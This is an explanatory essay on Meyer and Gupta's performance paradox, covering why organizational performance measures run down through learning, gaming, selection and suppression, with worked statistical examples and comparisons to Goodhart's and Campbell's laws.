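# The performance paradox: why performance measures stop telling good performers from bad

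## What Meyer and Gupta argued in 1994

The performance paradox is a theory in organizational research about the numbers organizations use to judge performance. Marshall Meyer, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, and Vipin Gupta set it out in 1994 in "The Performance Paradox", a paper in *Research in Organizational Behavior* (volume 16, pages 309 to 369). Their central claim is that the longer an organization relies on one of these numbers, the less the number helps to tell good performers from bad ones.

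Batting average in baseball, a player's hits divided by official turns at bat, shows the pattern. For most of the game's history it was the usual way to rank hitters. Over the twentieth century, the averages of most regular major league players converged into a narrow band. According to Meyer and Gupta, players had become better and clubs had become better at choosing them. But because the averages were closer together, a club choosing between two hitters to sign learned less from batting averages at the end of the century than at the start.

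A performance measure (or indicator) is a number that people use to judge how well a person, an organization or a system is doing. Meyer and Gupta say a good measure needs comparability and variability. Comparability means that people can apply the measure to different units or settings and compare the scores. For example, a hospital group can rank three hospitals by average length of stay, but it has no common figure for ranking its kitchens against its operating rooms. Variability means that the scores are spread out. If a whole class gets 98 on an exam, the scores are comparable but do not vary. Discriminating power, the ability to separate good performers from bad ones reliably, depends on both properties. Meyer and Gupta call the loss of this power over time "running down."

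### Three facts about business measures

The argument starts from three observations about how companies measure themselves. One is that companies keep adding measures. Nineteenth-century companies tracked cost and output in terms specific to their trade, such as a newspaper's circulation. By the 1920s they had added accounting ratios such as return on investment. In the 1960s and 1970s they added purely financial figures such as dividends and return on equity, and later they added scores for customer satisfaction, leadership and planning. The number of measures kept growing after 1994. In *Finding performance*, a chapter of a 2002 volume edited by Andy Neely, Meyer thought firms commonly had 50 to 60 top-level measures. The longest list Meyer had seen, from the Swedish financial services firm Skandia, had 117.

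The measures also correlate weakly with one another, so a company can do well on one and badly on another in the same year. Studies that Meyer and Gupta collected found that accounting figures and stock-market figures do not track each other closely, and that reputation rankings track neither. Meyer made the same point about profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency in his 2002 book *Rethinking Performance Measurement*. Across many firms, he wrote, any two of them are about as likely to diverge as to rise and fall together.

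Finally, the dominant measures keep changing. In surveys, companies' leading financial goal was market share in the late 1960s, earnings per share by about 1975, and return on equity a few years later. When Meyer and Gupta wrote, companies were naming share price and cash flow. Surveys found a sharper change in how firms judge large investments. The share of firms focusing on the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which a project's expected cash flows just repay its cost, rose from 13 percent in 1959 to 86 percent in 1988. Over the same years, the share relying on accounting measures fell from 50 percent to 12 percent.

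Those percentages deserve some caution. Rosenblatt and Jucker, in *Capital Expenditure Decision/Making* (1979), reviewed the investment surveys of the period and warned that the surveys had selected firms by various criteria. *A Critique of Capital Budgeting Questionnaires*, a reply in the same journal, argued that several of the surveys had design faults that led them to overstate how many firms used discounting methods, the family to which the internal rate of return belongs. Such faults probably can't account for the whole rise from 13 to 86 percent, but its exact size is uncertain.

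Later surveys also suggest that "replacement" is too strong a word, because firms seem to keep old measures while their attention moves elsewhere. The magazine CFO reported a survey in which more than 85 percent of finance chiefs used net present value (a project's discounted future cash flows minus its cost) in at least three out of four decisions, so it seems to have become the new leading measure. Yet in a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, over 80 percent of respondents called internal rate of return, net present value and return on investment important, although return on investment was the leading measure of the 1920s. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, compared finance chiefs' answers two decades apart and found their decision rules "sticky", while the goals they reported had shifted toward stakeholders and revenues.

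Companies do shift their attention to other measures, but without much satisfaction. Meyer cites surveys by the Institute of Management Accountants in which the share of respondents who had taken part in changing their company's measurement system rose from 35 percent in 1992 to 63 percent in 1996. The share who thought their measures served management's objectives poorly or less than adequately rose from 35 percent in 1992 to 43 percent in 1996, then fell to 33 percent in 2001, according to later figures that Meyer adds.

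### Running down and replacement

Meyer and Gupta argued that when an organization judges people by a number, their scores tend to improve, sometimes because they do better work and sometimes because they learn how to raise the score. Better performers also replace poor ones who leave, and some organizations conceal the differences that remain. In each case, recorded scores converge and the measure becomes less useful for telling good performers from bad. The organization still has to decide whom to promote and which division gets capital, so it looks for another measure on which scores still differ.

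A new measure has to provide information that the existing measures lack, so it will correlate weakly with them. This is what Meyer and Gupta mean when they call new measures "nearly orthogonal" to old ones. In statistics, two variables are orthogonal when their correlation is zero, but Meyer and Gupta use the term more loosely, to mean something closer to "non-redundant".

Suppose a shoe chain delivers 100 pairs to each of its shops every month and counts the pairs sold. Counting unsold pairs as well adds no information, because a shop that sold 80 has 20 left; the correlation between the two counts is exactly −1. The share of customers who come back within a year can add information. If it has a correlation of 0.2 with sales, sales account for only 4 percent of its variation (0.2 squared), and the chain can use it to distinguish between shops with the same sales. The two measures can be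 somewhat related, as long as one does not determine the other.

The paradox follows. Existing measures run down, new and nearly orthogonal ones take over, and organizations stay in control by not knowing exactly what performance is. A firm that fixed one definition for good would see everyone converge on it and would lose its means of ranking them. A firm that keeps moving can go on ranking people, at the price of never settling what the rankings are about. On this reading, weak correlation and constant turnover are what a working control system looks like from outside, however much they resemble confusion. (Later writers on the public sector gave the same name to something narrower, a weak link between indicators and the performance itself.)

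Researchers welcome two measures that agree, because the agreement is evidence that both are sound, but a manager sees the second measure as a waste of money. Meyer explained in 2002 that if all the common measures rose and fell together, any one of them would be enough.

### The General Electric case

General Electric is Meyer and Gupta's main illustration of orthogonal replacement. The company decentralized in the early 1950s, and headquarters' old budget targets no longer suited its self-governing units. The 1951 Measurement Project proposed eight new criteria: profitability, market position, productivity, product leadership, personnel development, employee attitudes, public responsibility, and the balance between short-range and long-range goals. These overlapped little with the old targets or with one another. Thirty years later, with the company under strain, management consolidated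 them into profitability and growth. It ranked performers on both and removed the bottom 10 percent each year. Once the company was stable again, the criteria were reportedly broadened to include more humanistic values. Meyer and Gupta infer that organizations elaborate their measures in good times and cut them back under strain.

Kaplan's account in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard* (2010) weakens the early part of this story. He treats the eight criteria as an ancestor of the balanced scorecard, the report that he and David Norton devised to set customer, process and learning measures beside financial ones. But he says the 1950s project never became part of the management system or the incentives of General Electric's operating units. Courts later convicted several of those units of price-fixing, and their managers blamed corporate pressure for short-term profit. If so,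 profit was the working measure throughout the 1950s, and the other seven were mostly aspirations. Even if they were orthogonal to profit, they had not replaced it, because nobody's pay depended on them.

The consolidation was also less tidy. According to the case study *GE's Two-Decade Transformation*, Jack Welch, who became chief executive in 1981, wanted each of General Electric's businesses to be first or second in its market. That goal concerns market standing and is close to one of the original eight criteria. Welch then sorted the businesses into three groups with different tasks. Core businesses were to reinvest in productivity and quality, high-technology businesses were to lead through research and development, and service businesses were to add outstanding people and make acquisitions.

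The idea that a shorter list of measures can help has some independent support. In *Hoping for A to Z while rewarding only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal ran computer simulations of organizations pursuing several goals at once. When they imposed many weakly correlated measures, the simulated organizations stopped changing, because hardly any change improved all the scores together. Pursuing a subset of the goals, or different goals at different times, got them to change again. This is a reason to use weakly correlated measures in turn, even if none of them has stopped telling good performers from bad.

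### Four rival models

Meyer and Gupta contrast their account with four others. In the maximizing model, which economists favor, a firm has one legitimate goal, its long-term value, and one measure of it, the share price. In this model, tying executives' pay to the share price improves performance, and the measure should never change. In the political model, performance is whatever the people in charge want it to be. This is most visible in government, where a new administration brings new policies and new criteria for judging them. Under this model, leaders will often choose goals that serve their own power or income.

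The constituency model adds workers, customers and other groups, each with a preferred measure, so the criteria change when the groups change or when power shifts between them. In the business model, measures form a causal chain. In a typical chain given by Kaplan, training employees improves service, better service satisfies customers, satisfied customers stay loyal, and loyalty raises revenue. Under this model, a firm should track every measure in the chain, and the chain is not supposed to change.

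All four treat a change of measures as either a disruption or something that shouldn't happen. Meyer and Gupta expect measures to change, and think organizations do well by maximizing performance on criteria that shift predictably.

Meyer's 2002 book adds a strong practical argument against the maximizing model. A share price describes the whole firm, so it can be used to compare companies but not to tell whether purchasing did better than sales. The business model is harder to dismiss, because the same book contains a good example of it working. Envirosystems leases sanitary waste treatment plants to building sites, schools and trailer parks. Its owner, Ed Moldt, tracks new leases, terminating leases, and postcards sent to newly listed consulting engineers, and from those three numbers he can predict revenue to within 1 or 2 percent over the next five to eight years. None of these measures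 seems to have lost its usefulness. But the technology is stable, the company has no real competition, and one person can see how each number relates to the financial results. In large firms, departments have the non-financial measures while the financial results belong to whole business units, so linking the two is much harder.

### Whether weak correlation only shows poor measurement

Much of the 1994 argument rests on the weak correlations, and there is a duller explanation for them. The measures may just be bad. Suppose that two measures record exactly the same performance, each with its own random error. Their expected correlation is then

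r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of real performance across firms and E is the error variance of each measure. With V at 9 and E at 1, the correlation is 0.9. Raise E to 36 and it drops to 0.2: the two measures now look nearly orthogonal although they measure one thing.

A defender of Meyer and Gupta could use the same formula. If E stays at 1 and V shrinks from 9 to 0.25, as it would if performance really improved across the board, the correlation again falls to 0.2. Correlations from a single year therefore cannot distinguish bad measures from ones that used to work; that requires a record of how the spread of scores changed over time. But neither case gives any reason to think that the second measure carries new information, which orthogonal replacement requires.

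Meyer conceded much of this. *Finding performance* takes the lack of correlation as a sign that measurement is poor, and asks why firms that pay people by these numbers would tolerate it. *The Performance of Performance*, a reply to the organizational researcher Bill Starbuck, agrees that measurement and data errors compromise performance data, but argues that other problems may be more serious, since most users want the data as a signal of an underlying quality, such as leadership ability.

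Others doubt that performance is a single thing. A research team writing on Social Science Space reported a validation study that divides organizational performance into four dimensions, including profitability. *The Myth of Firm Performance* argues more broadly that scholars treat performance as one general concept because doing so lends their work legitimacy, and that knowledge fails to accumulate as a result. If performance is several things, even accurate measures of it should correlate weakly, so the weak correlations need not come from measurement error or from measures running down.

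### Second-best measures

By 2002 Meyer had come to locate the trouble in the idea of performance itself. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines performance as something done, and notes that the word is often the opposite of promise. Economists mean nearly the reverse. For them a firm's performance is, in a phrase Meyer takes from Franklin Fisher, "the magnitude of cash flow still to come", discounted to its present value:

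performance = C₁/(1 + d) + C₂/(1 + d)² + C₃/(1 + d)³ + …

where C₁ is next year's cash flow, C₂ the following year's, and d the discount rate. Nobody can observe any of the C's today. Earnings, customer satisfaction and share prices are at most evidence about them, and Meyer therefore calls every measure of economic performance "second best".

Some second-best measures are still very good. The fundraising thermometer of a United Way charity drive shows pledges so far against a target, and organizers can trust it because they know how far it had risen by the same date in earlier years. If they suddenly doubled or tripled the target, they could no longer rely on that comparison. A mutual fund's past returns, by contrast, are precise but nearly useless for predicting its future returns. Meyer judges a measure by whether it predicted economic performance in the past and can reasonably be expected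 to do so again.

This also makes running down harder to deal with. Meyer points out in *The running down of performance measures*, another chapter of the book, that managers can hardly tell whether a better score reflects better performance when that performance has not happened yet.

Meyer's way out was to stop looking for better measures of whole firms. A firm is a bundle of activities, each of which costs something and some of which customers will pay for, so the task is to find out which are which. The costs were already within reach through activity-based costing, an established accounting method. For the revenues, Meyer describes a system at a company given the pseudonym Global Financial Services. It recorded more than 400 types of transaction for more than 100,000 customers, down to balance inquiries and requests for documents, along with the revenue from each customer. Analysts could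 then model revenue as a function of transactions, in the simplest form

Rᵢ = b₁n₁ᵢ + b₂n₂ᵢ + … + error

where Rᵢ is the revenue from customer i, n₁ᵢ is how often that customer made the first type of transaction, and b₁ is the revenue the model attributes to each one. Subtracting the unit cost gives an estimate of what that kind of transaction earns.

Meyer acknowledges that the method suits a firm that sells many products to many customers, because a firm with only a few customers has too few data points to estimate so many coefficients. It is also unclear why activity measures should last any longer than the ones they replace. Once staff learn which transactions have high coefficients, they can encourage more of them, whether or not customers value the extra ones, and the original estimates no longer hold.

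## Four ways a measure loses its power to discriminate

Meyer and Gupta attribute the running down of performance measures to four processes, which they call positive learning, perverse learning, selection and suppression. All four bring recorded scores closer together, but their effects on actual performance differ greatly. Meyer later summed up the result as a "use-it-and-lose-it principle".

### The four processes and turbulence

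Positive learning is real improvement that brings performers closer together. People work out what the measure rewards, try different ways of doing it, and copy whatever works. The worst performers have the most to copy and the best have the least room to improve, so the gap narrows. Meyer and Gupta's example is the convergence of batting averages. If every hitter in a league improved by the same ten points (.010), the differences between them would stay the same. According to *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002), positive learning eventually makes everybody so good that the indicator is obsolete.

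Perverse learning occurs when people learn to raise a score without improving the performance it is meant to measure. A teacher whose school is judged by test results can raise them by teaching better or by drilling pupils in the questions that usually come up. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite a survey by USA Today and the American Federation of Teachers, which found that teachers built their curricula around the expected test and sometimes helped pupils cheat. School budgets, teachers' salaries and principals' jobs depended on pupils' scores.

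Meyer's chapter in Neely (2002), *Business performance measurement*, describes one region of Global Financial Services that, from 1993, paid its staff by a formula with fixed weights for financial and non-financial measures. Staff learned the formula and earned substantial bonuses without delivering financial results. Managers added minimum targets, which made the formula hard to explain. They then replaced the fixed weights with their own judgment, and staff could no longer tell how their pay was set.

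Selection can narrow the differences within a group without any individual improving, because it removes the weakest performers. In baseball's farm system, major league clubs develop players in minor league teams and promote the best of them. As clubs got better at choosing, fewer weak hitters reached the majors. If ability follows a bell curve and the lowest fifth of players leave, the standard deviation among the rest (roughly, their typical distance from the average) falls by almost a quarter. The average also rises, which leaves the best players closer to it.

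Suppression hides differences in performance without changing the performance itself. When Meyer and Gupta wrote, test scores differed widely among New York City's schools, and some administrators wanted a reporting system that would have made the schools much harder to tell apart. Meyer and Gupta also describe a study of American hospitals in the early 1900s whose findings on patient outcomes were so dismal that the report was burned. Hospitals then judged themselves by their record-keeping and how well they followed procedures. Suppression is probably the easiest of the four processes to reverse, since anyone who obtains the original scores can use them again.

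Meyer admits in the same chapter that it is often impossible to tell from the scores alone which process is at work. The difference matters a great deal to the organization. Positive learning and selection remove many of the differences that the measure used to detect, so less is lost when it stops detecting them. If the cause is perverse learning or suppression, the organization still has poor performers but the measure no longer identifies them.

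Turbulence, by contrast, can keep an old measure useful for longer. Meyer and Gupta give the example of commercial banking, which was so unsettled in the decades before 1994 that past experience was a poor guide to what would work next or whom to promote. Without reliable learning or selection, scores are less likely to converge.

### The shrinking spread of batting averages

The most detailed evidence of convergence comes from the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wanted to know why nobody had hit .400 over a season since Ted Williams in 1941. In his 1983 magazine article *Losing the Edge*, Gould proposed that .400 averages were the extreme end of a distribution and had disappeared because the whole distribution had narrowed, not because hitters had got worse or pitching and fielding had got better, as was usually thought. When Willie Keeler hit .432 in 1897, fielders had not yet worked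 out where to stand. As everyone's methods improved, exceptional hitters had fewer weaknesses to exploit.

If that was right, the worst averages should have moved toward the middle too. For each league and year, Gould measured how far the five highest and five lowest averages among regular players were from the league average. The five highest were 91 points above it in the nineteenth century, 81 points above from 1901 to 1930, and 69 points above after that. The five lowest started 71 points below it. That gap shrank to the mid-40s early in the twentieth century and to the mid-30s later, then widened again in the 1970s.

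Gould later calculated the standard deviation of regular players' batting averages for every season. It was above .050 from 1876, when the series begins, through the end of the 1870s. It was never above .040 after 1911, and it stayed between .0285 and .0343 from 1942 to 1980. The average for regular players kept returning to about .260, partly because rule-makers adjusted the pitching mound and the strike zone whenever hitters or pitchers got too far ahead.

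Dan Fox extended the series to 2006 in Baseball Prospectus' *Schrodinger's Bat: The Myth of the Golden Age* and found that the spread had kept shrinking. A .400 batting average was 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for regular players in the 1920s and 3.98 above it by the 1990s.

A narrower spread does not prove that players improved. Batting averages depend on both hitters and pitchers, so they would stay the same if both got better, or worse, at the same rate. Fox therefore looked at how well pitchers hit. Clubs choose pitchers for their pitching, so their hitting should have changed less than other players' and can serve as a rough baseline. Pitchers have hit worse and worse relative to other players since 1871, which is consistent with a general rise in standards. But Fox mentions that it could also be because specialized modern pitchers have no time to practice hitting.

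Baseball also provides a test of the effect of turbulence. Each league grew from eight teams to ten in the early 1960s and to twelve in 1969, which gave many weaker players regular places. Gould expected the spread of batting averages to widen at both ends, but to his surprise only the lowest averages moved away from the league average. Even such a large expansion did little to reverse the long decline in the spread.

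### Hospitals, money funds and banks

In his 2002 book, Meyer looked for the same pattern elsewhere. For baseball, he compared the highest and lowest 10 percent of hitters with the mean and plotted the standard deviation by year, much as Gould had done. The other cases use different designs and differ in how much they can prove.

Meyer compared voluntary (nonprofit), for-profit and government hospitals year by year on average length of stay, cost per in-patient day and occupancy rate. A hospital's group does not depend on its scores, which makes the comparison fairer. But the group averages can converge while individual hospitals still differ widely. If every group averages seven days and hospitals within each group range from four to ten, length of stay no longer distinguishes types of owner, but it may still distinguish individual hospitals. Patients, insurers and managers mostly need to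 compare individual hospitals.

For money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, Meyer used the standard deviation of yields across funds. This is a better measure because it covers all the funds, not just the extremes. Meyer also calculated it separately for funds holding prime corporate debt and for high-yield funds, so a change in the mix of fund types can't easily explain the result, but changes in interest rates could. When rates move quickly, funds holding older securities lag behind those that have just bought new ones, and yields spread out. When rates settle, yields converge again, even if fund managers have learned nothing.

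Meyer's banking data are returns on assets, meaning profit as a share of everything a bank owns. They relate to the argument about turbulence, that an upheaval in the industry can make returns diverge after they have converged. But a wide spread is not necessarily informative. If some banks lost money only because their region had a bad harvest, the differences in that year's returns are weak evidence of who runs a bank well.

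### Nuclear plants and regression to the mean

Meyer's nuclear figures are harder to interpret. They show the number of scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) and safety-system activations at the ten best and ten worst plants. The conclusions we can draw from these curves depend on how Meyer picked the plants.

Suppose a hundred identical plants average six scrams a year, with the number at each plant varying by chance. In any one year, the ten luckiest will have about two scrams each and the ten unluckiest between ten and eleven. The next year, both groups will average about six, so the gap of more than eight scrams will disappear even though nobody has learned anything. This is called regression to the mean. Performers picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average next time because luck helped to put them at the extreme.

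Picking a new ten best and ten worst every year, as Gould did with hitters, avoids that problem, but the gap between the groups can still shrink as events become rarer, because chance produces smaller differences when there are fewer events to count. Suppose all hundred plants improve until they average one scram a year. The ten best now have none and the ten worst have about three, so the gap has fallen from eight to three even though the plants were identical to one another throughout.

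Grouping the plants by something other than their scrams would be safer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (1997) "Watch List" and list of "superior performers" could supply such groups, though neither would be ideal, since the regulator may have taken shutdowns into account when it drew them up.

Nuclear safety did improve, at least by one measure. Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, of Stanford University, modeled the risk of unplanned outages, most of which begin with a scram, and found that it fell substantially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Regression to the mean can't explain the drop, because it leaves the industry's average unchanged. But a measure runs down only when the differences between plants shrink, and a lower average risk doesn't mean that they did.

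The same problem affects some of the evidence that baseball players have improved. Several analysts compared the averages of players who stayed in a league from one season to the next, and took a drop as a sign of tougher competition. But players often keep their places after a lucky season, so their averages would tend to drop even if the competition stayed the same. Baseball Prospectus reports that Tom Tango adjusted for this and for aging and still found improvement, though at a slower pace over the last 30 to 40 years.

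### When a narrower spread matters

Suppose the scores really have converged. Meyer takes it as a premise that smaller differences in measured performance usually mean less capacity to discriminate. How much less depends on how far the scores vary by chance. The share of the spread that reflects real differences is the measure's reliability:

reliability = V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of true performance (variance is the standard deviation squared) and E is the variance that noise adds. Their sum is the variance of the observed scores. The same ratio gave the expected correlation between two noisy measures of one thing. It ranges from 0, when all differences between scores are due to noise, to 1, when they are all real.

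The following example is illustrative. A hitter with a true average of .260 has 500 at-bats in a season. If every at-bat is an independent chance, luck alone gives the season's average a standard deviation of

√(.260 × .740 / 500) ≈ .020

The physicist Chad Orzel got similar figures by simulation. He ran 100 seasons of 500 at-bats for each of two imaginary .330 hitters, and their season averages had standard deviations of .021 and .025. Players often win real batting titles by .010 or less.

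Now suppose the observed standard deviation across the league falls from .050 to .030, roughly the range of Gould's series. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance gives V, the variance of true ability, and reliability falls from about .85 to .57. If ability follows a bell curve, a club that compares two random hitters and signs the one with the higher average gets the better hitter about 87 percent of the time when the observed standard deviation is .050, and 77 percent when it is .030. The measure is less accurate but still quite useful. Mistakes also matter less, because the standard deviation of true ability has fallen by half, from about .046 to .023.

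A narrower spread does not always lower reliability, because noise can shrink too. Gould warned that teams in the 1870s played only 65 to 85 games a season, so their players' averages varied more by chance. With perhaps 300 at-bats per player and an observed standard deviation of .050, reliability would have been about .74, compared with .76 for 500 at-bats and a standard deviation of .040. Batting average would then be slightly better at telling hitters apart, even though the spread had fallen by a fifth.

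More observations can therefore restore the reliability lost to convergence, because noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of at-bats. In the example with a standard deviation of .030, a club would need about 2,050 at-bats, or four full seasons, to raise reliability from .57 back to .85.

Real hitters seem to be harder to separate than that. Albert (2004), in *A Batting Average*, fitted a model of ability and luck to the 2003 season. In this model, reliability after n at-bats is n/(n + K), where K is larger when players' abilities are more alike. Albert estimated K at 475 for batting average, which implies a reliability of .51 after 500 at-bats. A club would need about 2,700 at-bats to reach .85. Players' averages in 2002 and 2003 correlated at only .36.

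Waiting for more data can take too long. A club has to decide which hitters to sign this winter, and one who needs five seasons to prove himself will be five years older by then. But a large hospital can collect thousands of cases in a year, so it has less reason to drop a measure on which scores have converged.

A club can also look at a different statistic, such as strikeout rate. Albert found a correlation of .83 between players' strikeout rates in the two years, and a K of only 45, which implies a reliability of .92 over 500 at-bats. However, a club that relied on strikeout rate alone would be reliably measuring only one part of hitting.

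### When only some people game the measure

Perverse learning doesn't always bring scores together either, because people rarely all start gaming a measure at once. Suppose, again as an illustration, that schools' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that drilling for the test adds 12 points wherever teachers do it. If half the schools drill, and they are neither better nor worse than the others, the variance of scores becomes

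10² + ½ × ½ × 12² = 136

and the standard deviation rises to 11.7. As drilling spreads to the remaining schools, the extra variance shrinks, and once every school does it the standard deviation is back at 10. All scores are 12 points higher, but the schools are exactly as far apart as they were at the start.

Gaming narrows the spread only if weaker performers gain more from it. This is plausible when strong schools are already close to the maximum score, or when weak ones face the threat of closure and have more reason to drill. If ability follows a bell curve, the standard deviation in the example falls to about 6.3 when only the weaker half of schools drill and rises to about 15.2 when only the stronger half do. So Meyer and Gupta's prediction holds only for some patterns of gaming.

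Uneven gaming can also make a measure look better than it is. If the same schools drill every year, they gain extra points each time, and a statistician checking whether scores are repeatable will count those points as true variance. Reliability goes up even though part of the ranking reflects who drills. At Global Financial Services, the employees who worked out the bonus formula first may well have looked like the region's best performers.

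## How the claim differs from Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart's and Donald Campbell's laws both describe measures that stop tracking what they stand for, which is close to perverse learning. Meyer and Gupta claim that scores stop differing between performers, which can happen even when a measure is perfectly accurate.

### What Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell claimed

Goodhart, a British economist, was writing about monetary policy. The UK authorities had adopted a new approach to it in 1971, and Goodhart called the experience troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Central banks elsewhere were also starting to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own account of the phrase, each country tended to pick the definition of money that had so far had the most stable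 relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the chosen targets. Goodhart made an offhand remark at a conference in Sydney, based on limited observation, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes".

Goodhart's law applies only when an authority notices a relationship between two quantities and then tries to use one to control the other. The relationship then breaks down. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, adds that the relationship may have been genuine but dependent on the institutions of its time. It can break down without any cheating if banks and borrowers respond to new incentives. Goodhart also mentions that authorities may change their own behavior or overlook manipulation to claim success.

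Chance could account for part of what Goodhart saw. If every central bank picks the definition of money with the best record, some of those records will be partly due to luck, and the relationships will tend to look weaker afterward because of regression to the mean, even without any pressure on them.

The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on research practice, traces it to a discussion of examinations in her 1997 article on audit in British universities. *goodhart as epistemologist* points out the slip from Goodhart's "statistical regularity" to Strathern's "measure". Goodhart's version needs two quantities and a relationship between them, while Strathern's needs only one number and someone who turns it into a target. "Good" is also vague enough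 to include the ability to tell good performers from bad, so running down could count as an instance of Strathern's version but not of Goodhart's.

In the 1970s, Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programs, claimed that using a social indicator to make decisions can corrupt both the indicator and the work it measures. The more people use the indicator this way, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

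Campbell's law applies when a measure is used for decisions that matter to somebody. Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted census figures more than vote counts, although the vote had far more safeguards. He thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on votes and, until recently, hardly any political decisions had depended on the census. The law also requires someone to respond to the pressure, usually by gaming the measure. In Texarkana, a school program paid outside contractors according to pupils' test gains, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test questions. The scores no longer measured what pupils knew, and the pupils got worse teaching.

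### Losing spread and losing validity

Meyer and Gupta's claim requires only that people use a measure long enough to learn from it or select by it. The scores lose their spread first. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are about validity, which is how well a measure tracks the performance it stands for. A measure can lose spread or validity without losing the other.

Suppose every pharmacy in a chain improves its checks until all of them make one or two errors per 10,000 prescriptions. The chain can no longer use the error count to decide which manager to promote. This is positive learning, and neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's law explains it, because the count is as valid as before and would still rise if one pharmacy became careless.

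Job agencies show the reverse. According to van Thiel and Leeuw, governments want these agencies to help the people who need it most, such as the poor and uneducated, but judge the agencies by how many clients find work. The easiest way to score well is to take clients who would have found work anyway. Some Belgian welfare services did choose easy clients over difficult ones.

Suppose that 80 percent of easy clients find work at any agency. One agency takes equal numbers of easy and hard clients and places 40 percent of the hard ones, so its overall rate is 60 percent. Another would place only 30 percent of hard clients, but it turns them all away and scores 80 percent. The worse agency scores 20 points higher, so the ranking is wrong even though the scores are widely spread.

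The two failures are harder to separate in real data, because a narrower spread in performance also lowers the correlation between scores and performance. That correlation is the square root of reliability, so in the earlier batting example it falls from about .92 to .76, even though a hit counts for as much as it did before. A low correlation among current performers therefore doesn't show that a measure has lost its validity. A better test is whether someone's score would still change if their performance did.

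Meyer and Gupta's claim overlaps with the two laws in the case of perverse learning. When teachers drill pupils for a test, the scores become less valid, as Strathern and Campbell would expect. Meyer and Gupta add that the scores will converge, but this happens only if weaker performers gain more from the drilling.

### Van Thiel and Leeuw's redefinition

Much of the public-sector literature uses the term differently. Van Thiel and Leeuw, citing Meyer and Gupta, define the performance paradox as a weak correlation between indicators and performance itself, which makes a weak correlation simply a fault. Meyer and Gupta's 1994 argument centered on weak correlations between one measure and another, and they thought organizations could benefit from them.

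Van Thiel and Leeuw still attribute the fault to the running down of measures and its four processes. They stress that the paradox concerns reports on performance, which may be too flattering or too harsh. This makes their version more useful to a ministry that wants to know whether to believe a report, but it also puts both failures under one name. The indicators for the pharmacies and the job agencies would both correlate weakly with performance, although only the job agencies' indicator is misleading.

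Van Thiel and Leeuw also divide the paradox into unintended and deliberate forms. An unintended paradox can arise because the government asks for few figures, because a policy has vague or contradictory goals, or because the goals are hard to quantify, as with national safety. Heavy monitoring can also cause one, because staff learn which parts of their work count. In a deliberate paradox, an organization misreports its results, reports only on its most efficient parts, or accepts only the cheapest clients. They argue that this can happen only where the conditions for an unintended paradox already exist.

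The line between the two is blurry. The job agencies appear under both headings, and teachers who help pupils cheat appear under "unintended". That label makes sense if it refers to the policymaker's intention, since no minister wanted this, but the teachers surely did it deliberately.

### Police clearance rates

Van Thiel and Leeuw's main example of an unintended paradox is the Dutch police's clearance rate, the percentage of recorded crimes that they solve. The rate was falling, which suggested that the police were getting worse, but meanwhile more offenders were being arrested, prosecuted and punished. Wiebrens and Essers, who studied the figures in 1999, blamed changes in crime. Crime had become more violent, and a murder counts no more than a petty theft in the rate. More people were also committing crimes such as vandalism in groups, and catching four vandals who smashed one bus shelter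 counts as solving only one crime.

None of the four processes fits this case. Positive learning and perverse learning should both have pushed the rate up, but it fell. Better police forces did not replace poor ones, and nobody hid the differences between forces. The unweighted count had always ignored the seriousness of crimes, so suppression can't explain why the rate became misleading when it did. Van Thiel and Leeuw also describe a national percentage, which doesn't show whether the forces' scores converged.

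The two laws don't fit the Dutch case well either. Goodhart's comes closer, because the link between clearance rates and good policing depended on conditions that later changed. But a change in crime broke that link, whereas in Goodhart's law pressure for control breaks it. Campbell also used clearance rates as an example, but he described American police who, under pressure to raise them, failed to record complaints and offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they probably hadn't committed. The Dutch case doesn't involve such corruption. It is best described as an ordinary loss of validity, which van Thiel and Leeuw's definition covers but Meyer and Gupta's theory does not.

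The police may also have been doing less well than the retelling suggests. In the 2002 article *Celdagen zeggen meer over doelmatigheid politie*, Wiebrens proposed a replacement measure that the Dutch prosecution service had developed. It weights each suspect by the average sentence for the offense, so a rape suspect counts for 550 days in a cell and an aggravated assault suspect for about 61. Between 1996 and 2001 the police budget grew by 17 percent, measured in the units the ministry used to divide it among forces. The number of suspects grew by 1 percent and the weighted total by 3 percent, so weighted output per budget unit fell by 12 percent.

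The old indicator was bad, but the police may still have become less productive at solving crime. Wiebrens acknowledges that they may have done more of their other work, such as helping victims, for which there were hardly any figures. Forces' scores on the new measure did differ, with the highest in 2001 about 50 percent above the lowest.

### Hospital waiting lists

The case of deliberate manipulation comes from Britain's National Health Service, which had agreed that no patient should wait more than two years for an operation. Recorded waits fell, but they were counted only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals postponed consultations. Van Thiel and Leeuw conclude that the wait had merely moved to an earlier stage. Their source for the case, Smith's *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (1995), mentions evidence that average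 waits had increased.

This is perverse learning, and it fits both Strathern's wording and Campbell's law. It could also cause both failures at once. If every hospital can report that nobody has waited more than two years, the figure no longer distinguishes one hospital from another, and it doesn't reflect patients' experience.

A later case shows why Campbell's second claim should be considered separately. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new outpatients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, a BMJ article, gives an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The waiting times for new patients may have been entirely accurate, since the clinics did see those patients sooner. The harm was to follow-up patients, whom the indicator didn't cover.

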